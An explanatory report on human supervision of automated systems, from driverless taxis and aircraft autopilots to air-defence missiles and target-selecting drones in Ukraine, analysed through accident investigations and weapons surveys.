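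Researchers have begun to automate work on soft tissue too. In July 2025, a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot trained on recordings of surgery had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders without anyone guiding its instruments. It completed all 17 steps each time, but more slowly than a surgeon would. The organs were outside the animals' bodies, so the robot did not have to deal with breathing or serious bleeding. The experiment shows that software can handle variation in anatomy, but it did not test the emergencies in which a patient would most want a surgeon present.

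### Changing the surroundings instead of adding a supervisor

Designers of civilian robots have often reduced the need for a supervisor instead of adding one. Factories fence off their robots, surgical staff clamp the bone in place, and driverless taxi companies choose and map the streets their cars use. Where designers cannot keep people away, as on a shared factory floor, they often slow the machine down. A supervisor can get bored and miss a danger, but fences and speed limits work even if nobody notices it. These restrictions also make the robots less useful, since a robot in a cage cannot hand a worker a tool and a driverless taxi cannot take a passenger beyond its mapped area.

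Taxi companies also removed the standby driver, and there is a safety argument for doing so. The IIHS warns that people who supervise partly automated cars grow tired of the monotony and often trust the technology too much. The takeover experiments found that distracted drivers take longer to respond. A company that relies on standby drivers may also put less effort into making its software safe without them.

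Besides safety, taxi companies had a financial motive for removing the driver. A company that pays a driver to sit in every car saves no wages, so it has a reason to remove the driver even if the driver prevents some crashes. Comparing Waymo's crash rates with and without a standby driver would help test which arrangement is safer. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that the IIHS judged serious enough to report, 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 under supervision, but without the supervised mileage, these counts don't establish which was safer.

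Airlines have made the opposite choice and kept two pilots. This is easier to justify in a plane than in a car, because pilots train regularly for failures, share the work and usually have more time to react than a driver.

### Where the complexity rule strains

The Mars rover is compatible with the ICRC's rule that complex tasks and environments need more direct human control, even though no one steers it and it works on ground that nobody has visited. Communication delay rules out direct control on Mars whether or not it would help, and the rule applies most strongly where failure could hurt people. If a rover falls off a ledge, only the mission is lost. The rover does show that people will accept a great deal of autonomy in a hard environment when only equipment is at risk.

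The ICRC observed in 2019 that civilian autonomous systems generally performed simple tasks in simple environments with relatively low risks. Self-driving taxis are a more serious challenge to this rule, because they now carry people through crowded streets in San Francisco. Those streets are still a complex environment after they have been mapped, because a map does not show where a child will run into the road.

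Waymo's figures for individual cities give a rough test of how its cars cope with harder environments. On the kinds of streets Waymo uses, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, which suggests that San Francisco is much harder to drive in. Waymo's own rate is only a fifth higher in San Francisco, at 0.67 compared with 0.56 in Phoenix. In the IIHS data, however, Waymo's advantage over human drivers is much smaller in San Francisco (35 per cent) than in Phoenix (76 per cent). The IIHS used an earlier period and counted a wider range of crashes, so either improved software or the different measure could explain the conflict.

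Even on the less favourable figures, Waymo's cars did better than human drivers in the harder city. The complexity rule assumes that people handle the unforeseen better, which no longer seems true for ordinary driving on these streets. The assumption still holds for some decisions, such as what to do when the software can't interpret a road closure or an unusual obstacle. People then supply the judgement it lacks, and they have time to do so because the car can wait.

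The taxi companies have divided the work largely by timescale. Software handles everything that must happen within a few seconds, however complex, and people help with what can wait. The complexity rule works better if it treats difficulty as a reason to involve a person only when that person can judge better than the software and has time to do so.

### Who chooses the setting and holds the data

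Operators start where they expect to succeed. Waymo launched in Phoenix, which has wide roads and little rain, so its record there provides almost no evidence of how well it would drive in snow. Unsuccessful projects also drop out of the comparison. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in 2024, so a survey of driverless taxis in service in 2026 would not include it.

Companies also hold much of the evidence on human control. All seven that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo told Markey that requests for help per mile had fallen and that its software resolves the vast majority before anyone answers, but it gave no figures. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much remote help affects the crash record.

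Crash counts alone are not enough to compare the safety of self-driving car companies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counted 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police for Cruise and 10 for Zoox between 2021 and 2024, but neither company published the mileage needed to turn those counts into rates. California's new rules require companies to report mileage, system failures and stranded vehicles, which should make comparison easier, at least within the state.

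## Accidents under human supervision

Accident investigators can often use flight recorders, radar data and cameras to reconstruct what a supervisor was doing when a machine failed, sometimes to a fraction of a second. Crash rates cannot provide this information. In four well-documented cases between 1988 and 2018, disaster occurred even though people had the authority to override or restrain the machine.

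### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people aboard. The autopilot was holding it at 35,000 feet (10,700 metres) when the captain went to rest at about 2:00 universal time, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ten minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect. One co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
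| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 2:10:51 | A stall warning starts and sounds continuously for 54 seconds. The co-pilot keeps raising the nose |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet (3,000 metres) a minute |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the Atlantic, killing everyone aboard |

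An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots can recover by lowering the nose. These pilots could have done so, because the aircraft responded to their controls. It had been flying level when the autopilot disconnected, and all three speed displays recovered within about a minute. The aircraft would have stayed safe if the crew had held the nose angle and thrust roughly constant. Once it began to climb, they had less than a minute to correct the climb before the aircraft left the conditions in which it could fly normally.

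The pilots never understood what had happened. The cockpit displayed no message that the speed measurements disagreed. An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have masked the stall warning. The "flight director", a pair of bars on the screen that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and reappeared, at times pointing upwards. The stall warning cut out when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computer then rejected the readings that triggered it. When the co-pilot finally lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again, as if the correct action had caused the problem.

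Investigators attributed the crash to the pilots' control movements and their failure to recognise the stall. The reasons they gave included surprise, confusing displays and gaps in training. The co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but only for the moments after take-off, with no alarms, and never at high altitude. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, similarly concludes from aviation that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

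The autopilot's fail-safe was to hand control to the crew, and it did so just as the aircraft became harder to fly and its instruments became harder to trust. The designers had assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault, but this crew did neither, and each failure made the other worse.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

In Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's driving software hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The car was following a test route with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the collision from the car's data and footage from an inward-facing camera.

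| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the place where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The software detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
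| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h), killing her |

The sensors worked, but the software made no allowance for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her movement. It therefore kept treating her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane, and did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

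Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but nothing alerted the operator when the delay began. If the hardest braking the software was permitted to use could no longer prevent a collision, the car would slow down only gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

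The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software registered the emergency, judging by the speeds in the NTSB's data. Police estimated that it could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly.

An attentive driver would have had more time to react than the software used. At 44 mph, the car had to begin full braking about 1.1 seconds before impact. That left 4.5 seconds after the radar first detected the pedestrian, well over the average takeover time in the driving experiments. A driver might not have seen her that early, since she appears on the car's video only two seconds before impact. But investigators who visited the road at the same hour found the visibility considerably better than on the video, and the NTSB concluded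 that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

The operator was supposed to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds. It occurred on the same stretch of road during the previous lap, without incident. After such uneventful laps, an operator may come to believe that it is safe to look away.

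The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It said contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to counter complacency, as well as the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Uber disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The company relied on the operator as the main defence against a collision, but gave her a long, monotonous task and an alert that came too late to use.

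### Patriot missiles in the 2003 Iraq war

The Patriot, a US Army air-defence system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an engineer told him the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot's missiles fly lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and identification is harder, so the same rules for firing were much riskier.

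Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The classification criteria were broad enough to cover many missiles from around the world, most of them irrelevant to Iraq.

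The operators checked for an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) reply and received none. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

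The operators had about one minute to decide, and they fired. According to the British inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command found that they had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British inquiry did not dispute this, and listed those rules among the factors that contributed to the deaths.

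Commanders then tried to restore human control by putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready, but they left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says that the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire by itself. A missile launched at the false track hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

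An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. Ricks reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) that Central Command later decided no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and found that its largely automatic operation, suited to heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for the conditions. Crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong about nearly a third of them, despite the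 software's low error rate on friendly flights.

Crews had also lost some of the skills they needed to question an alarm. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to maintain situational awareness. The commander of the Army's air-defence centre described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

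The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications and added checks on decisions to fire. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews still made similar mistakes when tests departed from the script. He argues that a Patriot with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in, and doubts that even good training can make people reliable supervisors of it.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

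The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control. Fifteen years before the Patriot shootings, however, the crew of a US Navy cruiser made a far deadlier mistake when the decision to fire was theirs.

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 local time, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. The ship's crew soon suspected it was an F-14 fighter. They sent radio warnings, mostly on a military frequency the airliner could not receive, and got no answer. The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after he first learned that the aircraft might be a threat. Two missiles destroyed it shortly after 10:24, killing all 290 people aboard.

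The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code. The Navy's inquiry blamed stress, preoccupation with the expected attack and an unconscious distortion of the data. An operator had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport at Bandar Abbas, so the military code may have come from another aircraft on the ground there.

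The main displays also contributed to the crew's mistakes. They did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare successive altitude readings in the middle of a battle. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that software development choices by procurement officials and contractors contributed to this accident and to the Patriot shootings. That seems right, but the crew still made an error. They believed something else when the computer had the correct information, which is the opposite of automation bias.

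The captain of USS Sides, a frigate nearby, correctly concluded that the aircraft was not a threat. Unlike the Vincennes captain, he was not fighting gunboats and had less reason to expect an attack on his own ship. The Vincennes captain also knew what could happen if he waited. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles had hit the frigate USS Stark, whose crew had not fired in defence, and 37 sailors died.

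In the Vincennes case, a program that checked the aircraft's climb and its position in the corridor might not have fired. But the Patriot's program also checked a flight path, and the Tornado's happened to match a missile's. The Vincennes case shows that a human decision can be wrong, but it does not show that an automatic decision would have been better.

### A recent shooting in the Red Sea

A Navy investigation released in December 2025 found some of the same problems in a more recent shooting. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, shot down a US F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Both crew members ejected and survived. A minute later, the ship launched a missile towards a second F/A-18 and missed it by one or two aircraft lengths.

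TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's crew mistook Navy jets for anti-ship missiles during an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment was faulty, and the people on duty did not know it. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been failing for days. A radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar, and the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The crew ignored or did not hear calls for a ceasefire.

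The investigators judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and that he had "low situational awareness". The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group. Navy officials said they had found the IFF software problem on other ships and had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident.

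More than 20 years after the Tornado shooting, the Navy still had trouble with the equipment meant to prevent such mistakes. Leaving the decision to a captain did not make up for this, because he relied on the same equipment to know what was around the ship.

### Which condition for supervision was missing

In each of the four older cases, someone had the formal power to intervene. The table compares that power with the three conditions the ICRC requires for supervision: situational awareness, enough time and a means of intervening.

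| Case | Task | Environment | Time available | Power to intervene | Missing condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Keep the aircraft level after a sensor failure | High altitude, night, turbulence | Under a minute to prevent the stall | Full manual control | Situational awareness |
| Tempe | Detect and avoid a pedestrian | City road at night | 5.6 seconds from radar detection to impact | Steering wheel, brake and off switch | Situational awareness |
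| Patriot: Tornado | Separate missiles from aircraft | Crowded wartime airspace | About one minute | Decision to fire | Situational awareness |
| Patriot: F/A-18 | Separate missiles from aircraft | Crowded wartime airspace | Short; no published figure | Launcher status and power to abort | Situational awareness, including knowledge of what the control did |
| Vincennes | Separate a fighter from an airliner | Civilian air route beside a sea battle | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Decision to fire | Situational awareness |

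In each accident, the people in control lacked situational awareness, but for different reasons. The Tempe operator was looking away from the road. The Air France pilots were watching their instruments but could not make sense of them. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked information that other coalition units had, and the Vincennes crew misread the information it had. A rule requiring human supervision would not have changed any of these situations, because people were already supervising the machines.

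Having little time made it harder for people to regain awareness. Another minute might have allowed the Patriot software to reclassify the Tornado, or someone on the Vincennes to check the altitude. But the longest of the four decisions led to the most deaths, so one cannot rank the dangers by the number of seconds available. How well people used the time also depended on what they understood about the situation at the start.

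Both long stretches of boredom and sudden overload can leave a supervisor unprepared. In Tempe, a repetitive drive gave the operator little reason to keep watching. Patriot crews faced long periods of inactivity before a sudden alarm. The Vincennes crew, by contrast, was already occupied with a surface battle when an air threat arrived.

The cases also called for different responses. In Tempe, the operator needed to brake, and in the Airbus, the pilots needed to lower the nose. The Patriot and Vincennes crews needed to hold their fire. Requiring operators to approve each shot would not have saved the aircraft they shot down if the operators had approved. Holding fire can also be dangerous, as it was for the Stark's crew.

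### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports can show how control failed in a particular case, but not how often supervision fails. When an operator prevents a crash, there is usually no investigation, so successful interventions rarely enter the record. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines the Iran Air and Patriot shootdowns, along with those of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. Because all these cases are disasters, they can reveal recurring weaknesses but not a failure rate.

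The accident rate also depends on the denominator. The Patriot's two mistaken shootings made up 18 per cent of its 11 engagements, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called an unacceptable rate, but only about one for every 20,000 coalition flights. The first figure measures how reliable decisions to fire were, and the second measures the risk to a pilot on an average flight. Neither includes the mistaken attacks that operators prevented.

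Air France 447 is unusual because investigators could compare it with 17 cases in which other crews lost reliable airspeed readings in similar conditions but did not crash. Like the crew of Flight 447, those crews rarely used the official procedure, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. Failing to use the procedure therefore cannot by itself explain the crash. A more important difference may be how far the pilots raised the nose. In Air France's own earlier incidents it never rose more than 7 degrees above the horizon, compared with 16 degrees on Flight 447.

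Even these comparisons depended on someone finding the incidents. Air France pilots had reported nine in the year or so before the crash. When the airline later searched its recorded flight data, it found six more that had never reached its safety reporting system. Armed forces could similarly search their air-defence recordings to count how often the software misidentified an aircraft and how often an operator noticed in time.

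## How weapons with autonomous functions are used

Armed forces seldom publish such counts, so people who study autonomous weapons rely heavily on sales brochures, trade magazines and news reports. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a one-year survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), used such sources and interviews with experts. It recorded 381 military systems that 12 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, had developed or were developing.

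### What the SIPRI survey counted

Boulanin and Verbruggen found some autonomy in targeting in 154 of the 381 systems:

- 49 can attack targets without an operator's direct involvement, which makes them autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition;
- 50 help to find or track targets but leave the decision to attack to a person;
- 31 help operators in the same way, but open sources do not reveal whether they can also attack by themselves;
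- 24 are surveillance systems, nearly all of them unarmed, that pass information about targets to others.

If all the unclear cases could attack by themselves, there would be 80 autonomous weapons instead of 49. Most of the unclear cases are air-defence systems, the type that armed forces use most widely.

The survey counts models, so a prototype counts as much as a missile defence system that dozens of countries own. It also leaves out guided missiles and torpedoes, because mapping them would have required a separate study. Most of these pursue only targets that a person has assigned, but a few choose their own. The British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles, and in that mode nobody approves the vehicle it finds. The list of producers has also grown since 2017. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022), a report by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition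 that campaigns against autonomous weapons, notes more manufacturers from China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe.

Most weapons in the survey recognise targets by comparing sensor readings with stored signatures, a method that dates from the 1970s. It works for large, distinctive objects such as tanks, submarines and radars. False detections increase in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds, and the software cannot tell whether civilians are close to the target.

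### Defences, loitering weapons and sentry guns

The table shows how users control the four main types.

| Weapon | Permitted targets | Where troops use it | How long it is on | What the operator can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship and base defences | Missiles, rockets, shells and aircraft; sometimes small boats | Around a ship, base or city | Automatic mode usually for limited periods | Each shot, if there is time |
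| Vehicle protection systems | Incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles | Within metres of the vehicle | Little published; presumably while the vehicle is in danger | The whole system, but not a single shot |
| Anti-radar loitering weapons | Radars that match a stored signal | A search area set before launch | Up to nine hours | On newer models in supervised mode, the attack, until a few seconds before impact |
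| Sentry guns | People | Borders and air bases | Continuous watch | Every shot, because the gun waits for a command |

The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends US warships, is typical of short-range defences. The crew can adjust the range of speeds at which it treats an approaching object as a threat. The ship's version can also fire at fast attack boats, but the land version fires only at incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference mainly to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong target or harming bystanders. The designers thus responded to a more complex environment by permitting fewer kinds of target, which is consistent with the ICRC's claim.

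Air-defence crews also enter the flight paths of airliners and friendly aircraft into the system to mark out zones where it is safe to fire. Like the Patriot, other air-defence systems usually have both a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. On US ships with the Aegis system, full automatic mode is only for self-defence against anti-ship missiles. The rules for other systems are largely secret.

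Vehicle protection systems must fire too quickly for the crew to decide on each shot. One that needs 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires from at least 400 metres away, and some systems react in under a millisecond. The crew can switch the system off but cannot veto a shot, so their main decision is whether to have it on when people are nearby. Many of these systems use explosives that can injure bystanders, which is one reason the US military had not fielded any by 2017. Israel's Trophy system can also protect unmanned vehicles, and it reportedly shuts down if the vehicle loses contact with its operator.

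Boulanin and Verbruggen found only four loitering weapons in service that could find and attack targets by themselves, all of them Israeli. The oldest, the Harpy, operates only autonomously. The other three also have a supervised mode, and their makers seem to reserve the autonomous mode for attacks on air-defence radars. For other targets, such as armoured vehicles, an operator watches through a camera and can call off the attack. Azerbaijan reportedly chose the supervised mode when it used one of these weapons, the Harop, against Armenian forces in 2016. Germany, Britain and the United States cancelled similar autonomous weapons during development because of cost, technical problems and controversy. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

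Sentry guns were the only systems in the survey that used recognition software to detect people. South Korea's Super aEgis II can lock on to a person 3 kilometres away in daylight, but it works mainly from heat and movement and cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian. Its maker, DODAAM, originally designed it to operate entirely by itself, including warning and shooting people. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. The company says all its customers use this mode, though the fully autonomous mode remains available.

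### The pattern in 2019

In 2019 the ICRC found that existing autonomous weapons mostly attacked objects, in places with few civilians, and that users activated their autonomous modes for limited periods. Most stayed in one place, and almost all had a human supervisor who could intervene. The ICRC knew of none in use that attacked people without a person's authorisation, though this evidently leaves out anti-personnel mines.

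Some weapons fit this pattern only partly. Besides loitering weapons, the ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) mentions torpedoes that wait underwater in a capsule for long periods and can then attack autonomously. They are particularly hard to deactivate because radio signals hardly penetrate seawater. Users have given up both a short running time and live supervision, so they have to depend on the choice of targets and place.

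The pattern has at least two possible explanations. Armed forces may have restricted these weapons because they wanted to keep control, as DODAAM's customers did. Or the recognition software may have been too poor to identify anything except missiles against an empty sky and radars by their signals. If the software was the main obstacle, one would expect the restrictions to loosen as it improved and as armies found a pressing reason to use it. During the war in Ukraine, the software has improved and armies have had such a reason.

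### When a person chooses the target and the machine finishes

Pilots steer most small attack drones in Ukraine by live video. The radio link is weakest at the end of the flight, because the drone descends behind trees and buildings and comes closer to enemy jammers. Developers have therefore added software for the last stretch. The pilot marks an object on the screen, and the software stores its appearance, finds the closest match in each new video frame and steers towards it. If the link then fails, the drone can still complete the attack.

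There is good evidence that both sides use this method. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that it was the only way either side had used machine vision on a large scale for attacks by August 2026. In June, Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) also described drones that pilots still flew by hand until software took over near the target. An analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment says in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that drones increasingly finish their missions after Russian jamming cuts the link. Ukrainian researchers report the same of Russian drones and missiles in Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026).

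A drone that tracks an object marked by its pilot is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition if it hits that object. But if a marked lorry drives behind a house and a similar one comes out, the tracking software may follow the wrong lorry. The drone has then in effect chosen a target, though nobody intended it to, and the pilot may no longer be able to see or correct the mistake.

Some drones that the press calls autonomous only navigate by themselves. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports a Ukrainian defence adviser's warning that Russia's long-range Geran drones can compare the ground below with stored map images. This makes them less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam. US Tomahawk cruise missiles used a similar technique in the 1980s. A person can still choose the destination, so we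 can't tell from image navigation alone who selects the target.

### When the machine chooses the target

The best-documented case of a machine choosing its target in the war in Ukraine happened in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to Ukrainian officials and experts, the operators had sent the drone to the station and left its software to pick the exact target there. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the developers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and never reached the tanks.

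The evidence that nobody was steering the drone is stronger than usual. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the wreckage of Molniya drones that struck the city, but no antennas for contact with an operator. One computer was unencrypted, and experts said it held images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the drone would attack. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs.

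However, the findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The *New York Times* reporters saw the wreckage of two drones from the attack, but their article does not show the one that killed the three people. Meduza, The Insider and Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, all draw on the same investigation, so they do not add independent confirmation.

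"Fully autonomous" is also too strong, because a person chose to attack a petrol station in a city and the machine chose an object within it. The machine's choice is enough to meet the ICRC's definition, but the person's decision had already put civilians in danger. The deaths do not seem to have resulted from mistaken recognition, because the drone hit something on the way. A pilot with a working video link might have avoided the building or called off the attack when people appeared, but might also have hit the propane tanks and killed more people.

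Evidence that autonomous weapons have sought out and attacked soldiers is much weaker. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says that ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, where their software found and attacked targets without human oversight. In SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*, he describes this as a single test that killed Russian soldiers. He says it took place about two years earlier, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but the counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Ukraine officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. If the account is true, the test differed from the 2019 pattern in the most important respect, because the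 targets were people.

Ukraine acknowledges testing AI systems that select targets independently. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been dismissed as defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing them in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to Meduza, no deaths from those attacks had been reported by late August. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Fedorov expected the programme to survive his dismissal.

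### How jamming moves control to the moment of launch

A drone's radio link carries pictures to the operator and commands back. Jamming can block the pictures, so that the operator loses situational awareness, or the commands, so that the operator cannot intervene. In a missile defence system, supervision fails because the operator has too little time. A jammed drone may fly for many minutes, but its operator still cannot supervise it.

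When a drone loses its link, it may land, turn back, continue to the target that a person marked, or look for a target by itself, depending on what its designers decided. Scharre's classification of unmanned weapons counts continuing to an approved target as fail-safe and searching for a new one as "fail-deadly". Drones without an antenna, like those in Zaporizhzhia, are attractive because they have no link for the enemy to jam and no signal to detect.

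The change matters because it lengthens the time between the last human decision and the explosion. Suppose a pilot marks a vehicle from 400 metres away, and the drone approaches at 20 metres per second. The decision is 20 seconds old when the drone hits. If the army instead launches a drone without a link from 30 kilometres away, and it flies at 25 metres per second, the decision is 20 minutes old, and a bus may have stopped beside the target in the meantime.

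Whoever launches such a drone has to do in advance all the work that a supervisor would otherwise do during the flight. They need recent information about the place and a good idea of who might arrive. Operating limits work quite well for a radar on an empty hill, but would have done little for a petrol station, where customers come and go around the permitted target all day.

Unlike the delay that prevents engineers from steering a Mars rover, jamming is caused deliberately by an opponent, who will concentrate it where the fighting is heaviest. Control is therefore most likely to fail where soldiers, vehicles and perhaps civilians are packed closely together, which is also where more of it is needed. The opponent can also adapt to the machine. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) discusses dummy targets as a defence against AI guidance that jamming may no longer stop. A person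 on a live link might notice that a tank is made of plywood, or that a decoy stands next to a house.

Armies can counter jamming without autonomy. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, so it suits short flights to the front line better than attacks deep in enemy territory. Where a cable would reach, jamming alone is not enough reason to let a machine choose the target.

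### Interceptors and uncrewed boats

Ukraine also uses large numbers of interceptor drones, which ram Russian attack drones or explode beside them. After radar has found the target, a pilot typically steers the interceptor by video, and some makers advertise software that completes the approach. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h behind a drone flying at 185 km/h would close the last 500 metres in about 16 seconds. If they met head-on, it would take less than four seconds, and the software's quicker corrections would be much more useful.

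Even an interceptor that chose its own target would be closer to the old pattern than the Molniya was, because it attacks uncrewed machines in the air. The main risks would be to friendly aircraft and to people below. Restricting it to limited airspace and permitted speeds, as with the Phalanx, would reduce the risk to friendly aircraft. Advertisements and videos of successful hits seldom show how much the software did.

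Uncrewed boats have changed the war at sea without necessarily taking people out of targeting. In early 2024, Ukrainian explosive boats sank several Russian warships while operators watched by video and steered over satellite links. Defense & Aerospace Technology Report's *The Drone Revolution* (2026) mentions "mesh-networked" sea drones, which can relay each other's signals. Such a network can keep the operator in control for longer, because a signal with several routes is harder to cut, so it is not evidence that a boat selects targets.

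### Telling which mode was on

Outsiders can rarely establish whether a person or software made the final decision in an attack. On most modern drones the autonomous mode is a software setting, so a drone whose wreck contains both an antenna and a computer could have been under either kind of control. The Molniya drones were unusual because their missing antennas ruled out ordinary radio control. For a Harop or a Super aEgis II, an investigator would need the weapon's own records, which belong to the army or the manufacturer. Video of the attack is not enough either, because a skilled pilot can fly the same smooth final approach as software.

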